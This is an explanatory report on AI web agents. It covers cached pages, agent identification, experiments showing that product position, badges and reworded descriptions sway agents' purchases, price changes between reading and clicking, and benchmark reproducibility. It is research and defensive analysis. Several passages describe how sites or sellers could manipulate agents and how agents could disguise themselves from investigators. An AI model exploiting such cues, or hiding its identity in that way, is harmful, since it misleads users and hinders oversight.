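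It is also hard to compare the pages that an agent and a person receive at the same time, because the agent may be using a stored copy. Chen and colleagues found that the search services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reuse a page fetched for one user to answer another. After a page changes, answers can reflect the old version for anywhere from 30 minutes to more than a day. An agent that answers at noon may be using a copy fetched the previous evening, and an investigator who compares that copy with the noon page may mistake the difference for cloaking. Chen and colleagues got fresh fetches by adding a new tag to the end of each address, which the services treated as a new page. This method can test how a server treats the agent now, but it doesn't recover the old copy.

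### Should agents look like people?

Zychlinski proposes that agents vary their declared browser, screen size and other traits to blend in with human visitors. A server can't send agents a special page if it can't identify them.

An agent would probably have to disguise much more than its name to avoid being identified. Kang and colleagues tested six agent frameworks on their own site and found that no single feature was enough to identify an agent. But a classifier that combined request timing, connection settings, headers and behaviour distinguished agents, crawlers and people with 100% accuracy. Accuracy would likely be lower on the open web, which is more varied than one test site.

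A disguise that did work would also hide the agent from people with good reasons to find it, such as those investigating an incident. A site's log may be their only independent record of which page went to which visitor. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers identified themselves by name, so their requests were easy to find. xAI's used the names of ordinary browsers, sent a median of six requests per question and came from more than a thousand networks. The researchers could identify its requests only because they had put a private tag in every address beforehand, which nobody can do for an incident that has already happened. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) also found that several AI systems fetched pages under ordinary browser names, and inferred that one, Kimi, rotated through a long list of them.

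Legal guidance is limited so far. According to de Valois-Franklin and colleagues, a US federal appeals court in August 2026 vacated a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent. The dispute was mainly about the developer's decision not to have the agent identify itself.

Cloudflare favours having agents identify themselves to websites. Galilee and colleagues describe Web Bot Auth, a standard under which an agent proves its identity to each site with a cryptographic signature. This gives investigators a reliable entry in the site's log and would help them trace an agent to its operator, but it also lets a dishonest site reliably recognise the agent and serve it a deceptive page.

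One compromise is to have a signed agent carry out the task, but have its operator fetch the same page through an ordinary browser before any expensive or irreversible step and compare the facts that matter. The browser visit is undeclared, so site owners could object to it as they do to disguised agents, but it would involve one request rather than all the agent's browsing. This check would be little use on pages behind a login.

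An agent that works inside the user's own browser avoids part of the problem. It uses the user's real login, network address and browser name, so Marta's agent would get her member's price. The site could still recognise the agent by how it clicks and scrolls. Its visits would also be hard to tell apart from Marta's own in the site's log.

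## Shopping experiments in which agents and people choose differently

An agent can receive the same complete page as its user at the same moment and still buy a different product. This is the weighing case from the kettle example, in which the "Top pick" badge influences the model's choice but not Marta's. The experiments below don't involve hidden text, special pages served to agents, or the manipulative page designs that other researchers have tested on supervised agents.

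Ordinary purchase records can't show how an agent weighs what it reads. Shops put the products they expect to sell near the top of the page and give badges to products that already sell, so an agent may choose a product with a badge because the product is good. Researchers can remove this problem by assigning each product's position, price and badges at random in every trial. Products with badges are then no better on average than the others, so any difference in how often agents choose them comes from the badge. The researchers need many trials because a model's choice also varies by chance.

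### A mock shop with random positions and badges

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES, which shows eight products in two rows of four. The scaffold takes a screenshot and passes it to the model with an instruction to buy something that would suit a typical person. There are no further pages to open, so the screenshot contains all the information needed to choose.

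The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. They shuffled the products, randomly assigned "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and low-stock tags, and changed prices, ratings and review counts. The October 2025 version of the study covers Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with just under 4,000 choices from each.

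To separate the influences, they fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool for studying consumer choice. It gives each product j a score U_j, which adds up contributions from its position, tags, price, rating and reviews, plus a constant for whatever else the agent responds to in that product. The chance that the agent chooses the product is then:

P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ_k exp(U_k)

The sum includes all eight products on the page. The table below applies the published coefficients to eight identical products. If position made no difference, every figure would be 12.5%.

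| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, column 2 | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, column 4 | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 5% | 4% | 12% |

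Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row makes Claude Sonnet 4 choose it five to six times as often. All three models choose products in the top row more often, but the columns they choose from most differ, so a shop can't offer a seller one position that is best for every model.

The "Overall Pick" tag also had a large effect. If Claude Sonnet 4 chooses a product 10% of the time without the tag, adding it raises that to 24.3%. The tag adds 1.060 to the product's score, which multiplies the odds of it being chosen by e^1.060, or about 2.89, from 0.111 to 0.321. For a product with the same 10% starting point, the tag raises the probability to 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The "Sponsored" tag has a small negative effect, lowering the 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%.

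We can apply these estimates to Marta's two kettles, though ACES did not include kettles. Suppose A at €32 and B at €36 are otherwise identical, B has an "Overall Pick" badge, and position has no effect. For Claude Sonnet 4, the higher price lowers B's score by 1.623 × ln(36/32), or 0.19, and the badge raises it by 1.06. B's score is then 0.87 higher than A's, so the agent would buy B 70% of the time. GPT-4.1 would buy it 65% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 84%. Without the badge, each model would buy B about 45% of the time.

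Sellers can also shift these choices by rewording a product's description without inventing features. Allouah and colleagues had a second model do this for one product, which raised that product's share by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the buying model. Most rewrites made no clear difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the buyer.

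### Misreading and misweighing

An agent must have read a badge if the badge changes its choices, but an agent that passes over a better product may have either failed to read the relevant information or weighed it oddly. Allouah and colleagues ran a simpler test with eight products that were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one of the other seven in 28.7% of trials and GPT-4.1 did so in about 15%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always bought the higher-rated product.

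The researchers then read the models' explanations for their mistakes. Some models described all eight products as the same, which suggests they had missed the difference. Others identified the best product but bought another, sometimes because they preferred the "standard" price or rating. These explanations are only suggestive, since a model's account of its choice may not match what caused it.

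In a second version of the shop, the researchers replaced the screenshot with a ranked list of product data in plain text, so the models had no picture to misread. Position still mattered. Products did best in first place with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and in third place with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The "Overall Pick" label still helped products and "Sponsored" still hurt them. Image processing alone therefore can't explain these effects.

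Telling the models to ignore position made little difference in either version. When the researchers also told them to prioritise price, price influenced their choices more and the "Overall Pick" tag less, but position still had some effect.

### A new model version as a change in demand

In a separate experiment, Allouah and colleagues shuffled only the products' positions, 1,000 times per category. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one fitness watch, the Fitbit Inspire, in 45% of runs, and the other two models bought it in about 25%. Some stapler brands never sold.

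Even two versions of the same model can differ this much. When the researchers switched from the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash to its official release, the market shares of the same products shifted substantially, and the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top row. A seller on the bottom row would have lost sales even though nothing in the shop had changed.

A later poster from the same project, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Position effects still differ by model, sponsorship tags still make a product less likely to be chosen, and the platform's endorsement still makes it more likely. The percentages above are for the older models only.

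### Two products and a human comparison

Unlike ACES, the study in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) included human participants. Its tool, ABxLab, intercepts and edits web pages before the agent reads them. The agents had two product pages open in separate browser tabs and had to put the better product in the cart. They read shortened HTML for the visible part of each page and received no images.

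ABxLab could add one of ten sentences below either product's title, such as a claim that the product was a best seller or that Wirecutter, a review site, had made it its top pick. The researchers combined the ten sentences with 50 pairs of products and three conditions (no sentence, a sentence on the first product, a sentence on the second) to make 1,500 set-ups. They ran these with 17 models, then repeated them with pairs that had equal ratings and again with pairs that had equal ratings and prices, for more than 80,000 trials in all. Thirty people each made 50 choices, which together covered the original 1,500 set-ups.

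The table gives results for people and six of the models on the original pairs, whose ratings and prices could differ. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the chance of choosing a product when it has the feature named in the column heading. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| | Viewed first | Higher rating | Lower price | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +4.0 | +5.0 | +9.4 | +9.9* |
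| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | +46.7* | +32.5* | +37.2* |
| GPT-4.1 | +7.7 | +43.2* | +32.4* | +30.0* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −13.6 | +43.1* | +21.2* | +30.5* |
| GPT-5 | +16.7* | +61.8* | +24.5* | +13.4* |
| o4 Mini | +11.1 | +81.2* | +12.4 | +8.5* |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8* | +2.9 | −0.9 | +0.5 |

Ratings had the largest effect on most models' choices. For 14 of the 17 models, a higher rating raised the chance of choosing a product by more than 30 percentage points, although the ratings in a pair never differed by more than 10 points on a 100-point scale. GPT-4.1 Nano, one of the smallest models, almost always bought the first product it saw.

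When the researchers removed the differences in rating and price, the remaining cues had a larger effect. The added sentence shifted GPT-5's choices by 13 points on the original pairs, 22 points when ratings were equal, and 53 points when prices were equal too. Agents seem to use the added sentence partly to break ties.

Not all of this is bias. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", the second most effective sentence, halves the price per item for a buyer who wants two. Wirecutter's recommendation, the most effective, could also be useful information about a product. An agent that ignored such sentences would arguably make worse choices.

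The user's stated preferences also change how much each factor influences an agent's choice. Cherep and colleagues told six of the models something about the user's tastes, and the effect was close to all-or-nothing. An expert's recommendation had almost no effect when the user distrusted experts, but when the user valued them, the agents followed the recommendation almost every time and largely disregarded price and rating.

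### Rank in a longer list

Real shops show far more than two products, so a shopper has to decide which ones to open. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, August 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with field data (records of what people did outside an experiment). The study separately examined which listings shoppers inspected and which product they then chose.

People are less likely to inspect a listing the lower it ranks. The agents showed a weaker decline and searched more extensively overall. Unlike people, they were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. This fits a known weakness called "lost in the middle", in which language models make less use of information halfway through a long input than near its ends.

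At the choice stage, position mattered mainly when the models were set to low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how long a model works on a problem before it answers. Every model that penalised middle listings did so less at higher effort. Wadi and Ma suggest that when agents search, what a listing displays may matter more than its position.

### Why the estimates of position disagree

Position appears decisive in ACES but fairly minor in Wadi and Ma's study, partly because the studies define it differently. It means a place in a picture in ACES, the order in which the agent views two tabs in ABxLab, and rank in a list in Wadi and Ma's study. These can have different effects even on the same model. Claude Sonnet 4 strongly favoured the top row in ACES, but in ABxLab, with ratings equal, it was 38 points less likely to choose the product it saw first.

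Position also has a larger effect when the products differ little, as in the table of eight identical products above. In ABxLab, the effect of order on Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 2 points with the original pairs to 47 points when ratings and prices were equal. In ACES, according to the published coefficients, a rating a quarter of a star higher would cancel the top row's advantage with Claude Sonnet 4.

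An estimate taken out of this context can therefore mislead. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), an economic simulation, starts from a 77-to-23 split between the top and bottom rows and sets position effects at roughly eight to ten times the variation in quality and price. It describes this as a modelling assumption limited to the current generation of models. In a real shop where ratings differ by half a star, the assumption would probably greatly overstate the effect of position.

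Reasoning effort may explain another part of the gap. ACES left out reasoning models and switched reasoning off where it could, because shoppers want quick answers, and Wadi and Ma found most of the position effect at low reasoning effort. ABxLab's results only partly support this explanation. Order had no significant effect on the reasoning models GPT-5 and o3 when the ratings were equal, but it heavily affected Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is also a reasoning model.

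How strong a cue looks also depends on how researchers measure it. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) offered agents two matched products, added a sales claim to one and raised that product's price until the agents chose it only half the time. The extra price is what the claim is worth to the agent. Across 113,472 trials, mostly with seven models, six cues each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, so they looked equally strong. But the weakest was worth only 1.6% of the product's price and the strongest 21.4%. On a €32 kettle that is about 50 cents against almost €7, so an agent would choose kettle B, at €4 more, if it had the strongest cue but not if it had the weakest.

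Buecheler and colleagues also show how a strong position effect can disappear in an average. If an agent always takes the first product, and the product with the sales claim comes first in half the trials, the agent will choose that product 50% of the time, as if it had no preference. GPT-4.1 Nano shows the same pattern in the table above, with a very large effect of order and almost no effect of anything else.

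These price equivalents are much lower than those in ACES, where the "Overall Pick" tag was worth between 65% and 138% of the product's price. This may be partly because a tag from the shop deserves more trust than a seller's own claim. In a matched pair, price is also the only other difference, so even a small gap can settle the choice. The ACES figures are also based on the assumption that an agent's reluctance keeps growing as the price rises, but Cherep and colleagues found that modest differences were often enough to trigger a response and larger ones added little. I'd therefore treat the ACES price equivalents as rougher than its estimates for the tags themselves.

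### Whether people and agents faced the same choice

In ABxLab, people chose between two products in an interface built for that purpose, while agents read shortened HTML in browser tabs. Some of the difference between their choices could come from what each received. The human sample was also only 30 people, too few to measure a modest effect. The 5-point effect of ratings wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show that people ignore ratings.

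People also have their own tastes. Suppose 45 of 100 shoppers want kettle A for its colour, 45 want kettle B for its handle and 10 have no preference. A price cut that wins over all 10 undecided shoppers changes the result by 10 percentage points. An agent with no instructions about colour or handles may be undecided in all 100 runs, so the same price cut could change the result by 100 percentage points. The agent would look ten times as sensitive to price, although it treats price just as the undecided shoppers do.

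Agents seem unusually sensitive to ratings, but their response to price looks closer to that of human shoppers. Cherep and colleagues cite a field experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair in which an extra half star raised sales by about 5%. In ACES, an extra tenth of a star raised a product's chance of being chosen by Claude Sonnet 4 from 10% to 15.4%, an increase of more than half, though the two settings differ. On price, Allouah and colleagues estimate that a 1% rise reduces sales of a product with a small market share by 1.6% to 2.2%, which is broadly in line with estimates for human shoppers.

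Field data like those used by Wadi and Ma capture real shopping, which a short online task can't. But they are a fair human baseline for measuring the effect of position only if the products were ranked at random. If a shop lists its most popular products first, people will seem to favour the top of the list more than they do. People in the field also have particular needs and limited patience, while an agent can easily open another listing. The cleanest comparison would give people and agents the same needs and the same randomly ordered pages.

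All these comparisons are limited by the age of the models tested. ACES's detailed figures and the ABxLab results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and Buecheler and colleagues ran their full set of cues only on GPT-4o, which is older still. Current agents probably have some preferences about position and badges, but these may differ from the ones found in these studies.

### Page copies and "the best option"

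How likely an agent is to buy the wrong product depends partly on its model, so even a perfect copy of the page doesn't show an investigator how likely the purchase was. On a page of eight identical products, GPT-4.1 would choose the one in the top left corner 37% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 11%. If an agent running on GPT-4.1 bought the product in that corner, an investigator who tested the page on Claude Sonnet 4 might think the purchase odd, although it was GPT-4.1's most likely choice.

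The model's product name may not be enough either, since the preview and the official release of Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to choose from opposite rows. The investigator needs the exact version, the reasoning setting and the wording of the user's request. If the company has withdrawn that version, nobody can measure its preferences again, even if the page is intact.

A user may also approve a purchase because she misunderstands how the agent ranked the options. When Marta's agent reports that kettle B is "the best option", she may take this to mean the cheapest kettle that is reliable enough, but the agent may have put B first because of its badge. She could then approve a ranking she would have rejected had she known the reason for it, even if both she and the agent read the page correctly.

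Telling the agent more about what Marta wants would help, but the ABxLab results suggest that an agent told only about a tight budget may give up a much better kettle to save a euro. If the agent favours the top row, asking it to ignore position probably won't fix that. Marta would learn more from seeing the recommendation next to the runner-up, kettle A, which has the same rating and costs €4 less.

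## Pages that change between reading and acting

In the shopping experiments, the page did not change while the model chose. On a live page, prices refresh, advertisements load late and items sell out, and a model may take ten seconds to decide where to click. An agent can read such a page correctly, weigh the options as its user would, and still pay a price the user had ruled out because the price changed before it clicked.

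Programmers call this kind of fault "time of check to time of use", and MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses lists it as *CWE-367*. In the classic case, a privileged program checks that a user may write to a file, then opens the file by name. If someone puts a different file under that name between the two steps, the program writes to something the user had no right to change. One remedy is an atomic operation, which combines the check and the use in a single step that nothing can interrupt.

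Jiang, Liu and colleagues point out in *Atomicity for Agents* (March 2026) that browsers offer agents no such operation. The page keeps running its scripts while the model reasons, and the agent has no standard way to freeze it. People also take time between reading and clicking, but they watch the page as they reach for the button and usually notice when an advertisement moves under the pointer. Agents mostly can't do this. Li and Shi note in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (2026) that these agents receive one screenshot per action and nothing in between.

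### How long the gap lasts and when it matters

According to Jiang and colleagues, a single reasoning step takes 5 to 15 seconds. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) timed the interval between screenshot and action for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks. It averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. Faster models would shorten this interval, but a page can change in a fraction of a second.

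Many changes during the gap are harmless, and the definition that Jiang and colleagues use excludes them. Let s_c be the state of the page when the agent reads it and s_u its state when the action arrives. Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The fault occurs when:

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

If a new advertisement appears at the foot of the page after the agent reads it, the page has changed but the agent's click still works as intended. An advertisement that pushes the "Buy" button down can make the click land on something else.

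### Layout changes, data changes and expiring states

Layout changes add, remove or move elements on the page. For example, a shop's rotating banner shows promotion A when the agent reads the page and promotion B when the agent clicks, so the agent opens B. Jiang and colleagues found that an advertisement on the Forbes home page loads late and covers part of the area a reader would click to continue.

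Data changes alter a value the agent's decision depended on without changing the page's layout. In one test, the agent is allowed to buy a plane ticket for $600 or less. It reads a price of $500, but the price rises to $700 while the model reasons, and the purchase button stays in the same place.

When a state expires, the page may look much the same, but the next step is no longer valid. For example, a one-time login code may expire before the agent submits it. If the agent requests a new code and takes just as long again, it can repeat the failure indefinitely. In *One Step, Four Clocks* (November 2026), Chen and Wang tested the model Qwen3.8-27B with a notification that vanished after 4 seconds. In every trial, the model identified the right target but clicked too late because it took 5.3 seconds to respond. When they froze the page while the model reasoned, it always succeeded.

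### Ten agents on fourteen pages

Jiang and colleagues built nine test pages that changed on a fixed schedule. They added five cases from real sites: the rotating banners on eBay and Amazon, live prices on Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, and a shared Google Sheets document. They ran ten open-source agents, including sample agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, on all 14 cases.

Seven of the ten agents went wrong in all 14 cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, each went wrong in nine. In total, the agents went wrong in 125 of the 140 combinations of agent and case, or 89%.

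Those three avoided the fault in all five layout cases because they act on elements rather than screen positions. A click on an element follows it if it moves and usually fails if it has gone, while a click at coordinates lands on whatever is there at the time. Midscene, which reads the page's structure but clicks by coordinates, went wrong in every layout case. Acting on elements doesn't help when a price changes, because the button stays the same.

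The 89% is not an error rate for everyday browsing, because the researchers timed the changes on their own pages to fall in the gap between reading and acting, and their table shows only whether each agent went wrong in a case, not how often. Two of the real-site tasks were to report the current price of a share or of Bitcoin, which changes every few seconds, so even a person reading the figure aloud might fail. The results do show that none of the ten agents had a working safeguard against data changes or expiring states.

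### The check before execution

The remedy that Jiang and colleagues propose is a check just before each action:

1. When the scaffold reads the page, it attaches two monitors that browsers already provide. One records added or removed elements, altered text and changes to selected attributes, such as a link's destination. The other records changes in the size of visible elements.
2. Both monitors keep recording while the model reasons.
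3. Just before acting, the scaffold looks at what they have recorded. If there is nothing, it carries out the action.
4. If there is anything, it cancels the action and alerts the user.

In tests, OpenAI's sample agent went wrong in all 14 cases without the check and, over ten runs of each case, in none with it. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step and cut the gap between reading and acting from about 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds.

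A written warning to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, because the model still chose its action from the old view. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) reports a similar result for a GPT-4o agent that called software tools for email, banking and travel. Rewriting users' requests to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53, out of 66 tasks.

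The check's perfect score does not reflect its main drawback, which is that it can stop the agent needlessly. An agent that never acted would also score perfectly, because it would make no wrong clicks. Jiang and colleagues do not report how many tasks the protected agent finished or how often the check stopped it needlessly, though they acknowledge that refreshed advertisements can trigger unnecessary alerts. If one advertisement refreshes every 30 seconds and a task involves 100 seconds of reasoning, the user will get about three unnecessary alerts. On a page of live share prices, the agent could hardly act at all while the market was open.

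Xu's alternative compares the screen before and after the model reasons. It stops the action if the area around the click looks different, if more than 0.2% of the rest of the screen has changed, or if a new window has a suspicious title. With Claude Opus 4.6, it caught all 180 visible changes that Xu staged and raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials. But those trials took place on a quiet desktop. A standard 300-by-250-pixel advertisement covers 3.6% of a 1920-by-1080 screen, so a single ad refresh could stop the agent. When a change had no visible effect, the comparison stopped only one of 45 actions, and it did so by accident.

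Chen and Wang compared two ways for an agent to respond when a check detects a change. The agent can run the model again, or it can keep the model's decision and update only the outdated detail, such as a click position or a login code. When a login code changed once, running Qwen3.8-27B again succeeded in 98 of 100 trials and updating the code succeeded in all 100. When the target was a balloon drifting at 4 pixels per second, updating the position always worked, but running the model again always failed because the balloon had moved by the time the second answer arrived.

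An update of this kind would suit prices well, because ordinary code could read the new price and compare it with the user's limit in milliseconds. But someone has to specify which number on the page the code should read, and Chen and Wang wrote their updates separately for each task. If the new price is over the limit, updating the number isn't enough, because the agent should no longer buy.

### A purchase at the wrong price

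In an invented example, Daniel tells his agent to buy a coffee grinder if it costs no more than £50. The agent opens the product page at 10:00:00 and reads a price of £48. At 10:00:06 the shop raises the price to £55. Because £48 was within the limit, the model returns a click on "Buy now" at 10:00:09, and the shop charges £55. The next page shows only "Thank you for your order". Daniel sees the receipt at 10:40, opens the product page and takes a screenshot.

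| Record | Moment it describes | Price | Likely conclusion from this record alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace (the stored record of the run) | 10:00:00 | £48 | The agent respected the ceiling |
| Receipt | 10:00:09 | £55 | The agent ignored the ceiling |
| Daniel's screenshot | 10:40 | £55 | The agent misread the price |

All three records are accurate. They seem to contradict one another only if Daniel assumes that each shows the price at the time of purchase. This mistake is easy to make because the trace lists the click at 10:00:09 straight after the £48 reading and doesn't show that the reading was nine seconds old. If the shop had dropped the price back to £48 by 10:40, the screenshot would have matched the trace, and Daniel might have accused the shop of overcharging him.

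The agent made the right decision for the page it read, but Daniel paid £5 more than he had allowed. If the page had displayed the new price at 10:00:06, the check would have detected the change and cancelled the click.

### Ordinary and deliberate change

A shop's price can change because a sale ends, a competitor raises its price, or software reprices the item every few minutes. A dishonest shop could also raise the price a few seconds after the page opens, hoping that an agent is already committed to buying. Jiang and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, who controls the website but makes only small changes that look normal to a human visitor.

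Daniel's trace would be identical in all these cases because it contains only one view from before the change and one from after the purchase. Even a trace that captured the price rising from £48 to £55 would not show why it rose.

Repeated visits can rule out some explanations for a price change. If the price rises at the same clock time for everyone, the shop is probably repricing. If an investigator opens the page at irregular times and the price always rises six seconds later, something about the visit triggers the change. This can be innocent, since some pages display a stored price before loading the current one. To establish intent, the investigator would need evidence from the shop, such as the page's code, its price history or internal messages.

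The Forbes advertisement is similarly ambiguous. A site may earn money from accidental clicks, but advertisements loaded late and covered page content long before agents existed.

### What the check does not cover

It is hard to time a change to fall within the remaining 0.13 seconds. If the reasoning time is equally likely to fall anywhere between a and b seconds, and the gap lasts w seconds, a change on a preset timer lands in the gap with a probability of at most w / (b − a). With reasoning times of 10 to 15 seconds, that is 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. In trials by Jiang and colleagues, the change landed in the gap 2 times in 1,000 with a fixed delay and 3 times in 1,000 with a random one. These rates are below 2.6% perhaps because real reasoning times vary more than the formula assumes. The risk to one user is small, but a site with 10,000 agent visits a day could still cause about 20 wrong clicks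 a day.

The monitors also miss some changes on the page itself. They cover embedded frames only when the frames come from the same site, which excludes many advertisements and payment forms. Redrawing a figure on a canvas may not change any page element. The second monitor records size but not position, so it could miss a button that a style animation moves sideways. Comparing screenshots would catch visible changes like these, and monitoring the page's structure should catch many invisible ones, so the two methods work better together.

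Both methods detect only changes made since the agent last read the page. If the agent reads the price on the product page and places the order five steps later, the check before the final click covers only the last step. If the price has changed, a later page may show the new one, but the model still has to detect it and compare it with the price ceiling again. Waiting for the user's approval also lengthens the time between reading and acting.

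The most serious gap is that the monitors miss changes on the server that the page doesn't display. If the shop raises the price in its database while Daniel's page still shows £48, the monitors record nothing and the purchase goes through at £55. They also record nothing if another customer buys the last grinder and the page doesn't update. In the plane-ticket test, the page that opened after the click didn't display the latest price either, so the agent couldn't notice the change there.

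Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could let an agent attach a condition to a click and block the click if the condition no longer holds. This would close the 0.13-second gap, but the browser can check the condition only against what the server has already sent. Lilienthal and Hong merged pairs of tool calls into single operations, which cut the average time between check and use from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. This leaves less time for the page to change, but a price ceiling is secure only if the server checks it while taking the payment. Stock exchanges already do this with limit orders, which set the highest price a buyer will pay. Few shops offer anything similar, but a payment card with a £50 limit would give Daniel much the same protection.

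## Repeating agent tests on live and frozen websites

Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with scoring rules. The comparison works only if scores from different teams or months mean the same thing. On live websites they often don't, because the pages change between tests.

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark of this kind, with 643 tasks on 15 live sites, including Amazon, Booking.com and Google Flights. The researchers' own agent ran on GPT-4 Turbo, had at most 15 steps per task, and completed 59.1% of the tasks according to human reviewers. They chose live sites because an agent in real use has to cope with pop-ups and constant updates, but this choice made many of the answers unstable. They could list every correct answer, and expect the list to hold even in the short term, for only 22.3% of the tasks. The other tasks were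 open-ended, had too many correct answers to list, or asked for something that changes, such as an air fare.

### Why live scores don't compare

*Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) reports 11 shortcomings that two reviewers found in an audit of all 643 tasks. More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates, such as a hotel stay in Bali from 1 to 4 January 2024, which no agent can now book. Later teams moved the dates forward, often without saying how far. How far they moved them affects difficulty, because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month.

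The location a test is run from also affects what the agent sees. ESPN shows or hides whole sports depending on the visitor's country, and sites in the EU add cookie banners. The developers of one agent, Agent-E, ran their tests from India, but most teams didn't report a location. Some sites also intermittently show CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep automated visitors out. Agent-E's developers counted these as failures, but most teams didn't say how they handled them.

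Teams also changed the tasks. Browser Use's developers removed 55 that they called impossible and reported that their agent succeeded on 89% of the remaining 588. Akkil and colleagues thought many of the removed tasks were merely difficult. If the agent had failed all 55, it would have scored 81% on the full set. The developers of another agent, Skyvern, changed a task that asked for a five-star cookie recipe to ask for one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find.

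Even the same runs can get different scores, depending on how they are judged. Hongliang He and colleagues had three models judge their GPT-4 agent's runs. Claude 3 Opus put its success rate at 55.1%, GPT-4V at 57.1% and GPT-4o at 63.0%. On a sample of 300 tasks, GPT-4V put the rate at 47.7% when shown only the last screenshot of each run and 58.3% when shown all of them. Browser Use's developers manually rechecked only the runs that their automatic judge had marked as failed or unknown, so their corrections could only raise the score.

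### Stricter rules for live tests

Akkil and colleagues rewrote the benchmark as 535 tasks. Each task specifies the website the agent must use, and a script sets the dates relative to the day of the test, for example 20 days ahead. A person may step in only to solve a CAPTCHA, and the agent may retry only after an external failure such as a site outage. Two people judge each task against written criteria. The researchers also recommend using a US network address and recording a video of every run.

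The two judges agreed 95.9% of the time. He et al. reported agreement between their human judges as a kappa of 0.7, which isn't directly comparable because kappa discounts agreement by chance. But in the same study, GPT-4V agreed with the human judges 85.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70, which suggests that the new criteria made judging more consistent.

Under these rules, OpenAI's Operator, a web agent from January 2025, completed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original benchmark. With 535 tasks, chance would usually move the score by no more than 4 points, which is too little to explain the gap. But the retest doesn't show that OpenAI's figure was wrong, because the two tests used different tasks. Akkil and colleagues had replaced easy tasks with harder ones, and OpenAI had removed an unknown number from its own test. Akkil and colleagues work for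 Emergence AI, whose Agent-E competes with Operator.

The rules make task difficulty more stable, but the pages still change. Operator completed every task on Apple's site but only 35% of those on Booking.com, so a redesign of one site could noticeably change the overall score.

### The same site in six versions

*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) directly measures the effect of redesigns. It uses an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each built in six versions based on archived pages from different periods of the web. The oldest versions have features like a search box at the bottom of the page, and a modern one has icons and pop-up advertisements. The articles, products and tasks are the same in every version, and a fixed program scores the results.

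The table shows the success rate of one small open model, Qwen-3 VL 8B, when it read the pages in three ways. Marked screenshots have numbered boxes around the elements the agent can click.

| Site version | HTML | Accessibility tree | Marked screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | 27.8% | 20.7% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 23.3% | 22.0% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 22.6% | 24.6% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 24.6% | 27.5% | 21.4% |
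| 5 (modern) | 20.4% | 19.4% | 14.2% |
| 6 (minimal) | 27.2% | 23.9% | 21.0% |

With marked screenshots, the same model was eight times as successful on version 4 as on version 1. With HTML and the accessibility tree, the best and worst of the six versions differed by 7.4 and 8.1 points, which chance could explain. Each success rate comes from 309 runs, so chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 6 points, and sometimes a larger one. People completed 97.1% of the tasks in every version.

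Training on one version of a website can make an agent more fragile. After Ishmam and Marino trained the text model Qwen-3 4B on version 1, it completed 23.0% of tasks there but only 9.7% on version 5. All the models in the study had at most 12 billion parameters, so larger ones may be less affected by a redesign.

### Replicas that stay the same

Researchers can avoid changes to live websites by running their own. *WebArena* (2023) did this because CAPTCHAs and unpredictable changes to live sites prevented fair comparisons over time. *REAL*, by Garg, Caples and colleagues, imitates 11 well-known sites, including Amazon, Gmail and Uber. It fixes every price, message and available time slot, and stops the clock at a set date. The agent starts logged in, and there are no CAPTCHAs. The browser stores everything the agent changes, such as the items in a shopping basket, and opening a special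 address undoes these changes.

A program scores tasks such as booking a flight by comparing the stored data before and after the run to check that it changed as the task required. A language model judges answers to questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the main 2025 comparison, completed 46 of the 112 tasks (41%). People given three minutes per task completed 96%.

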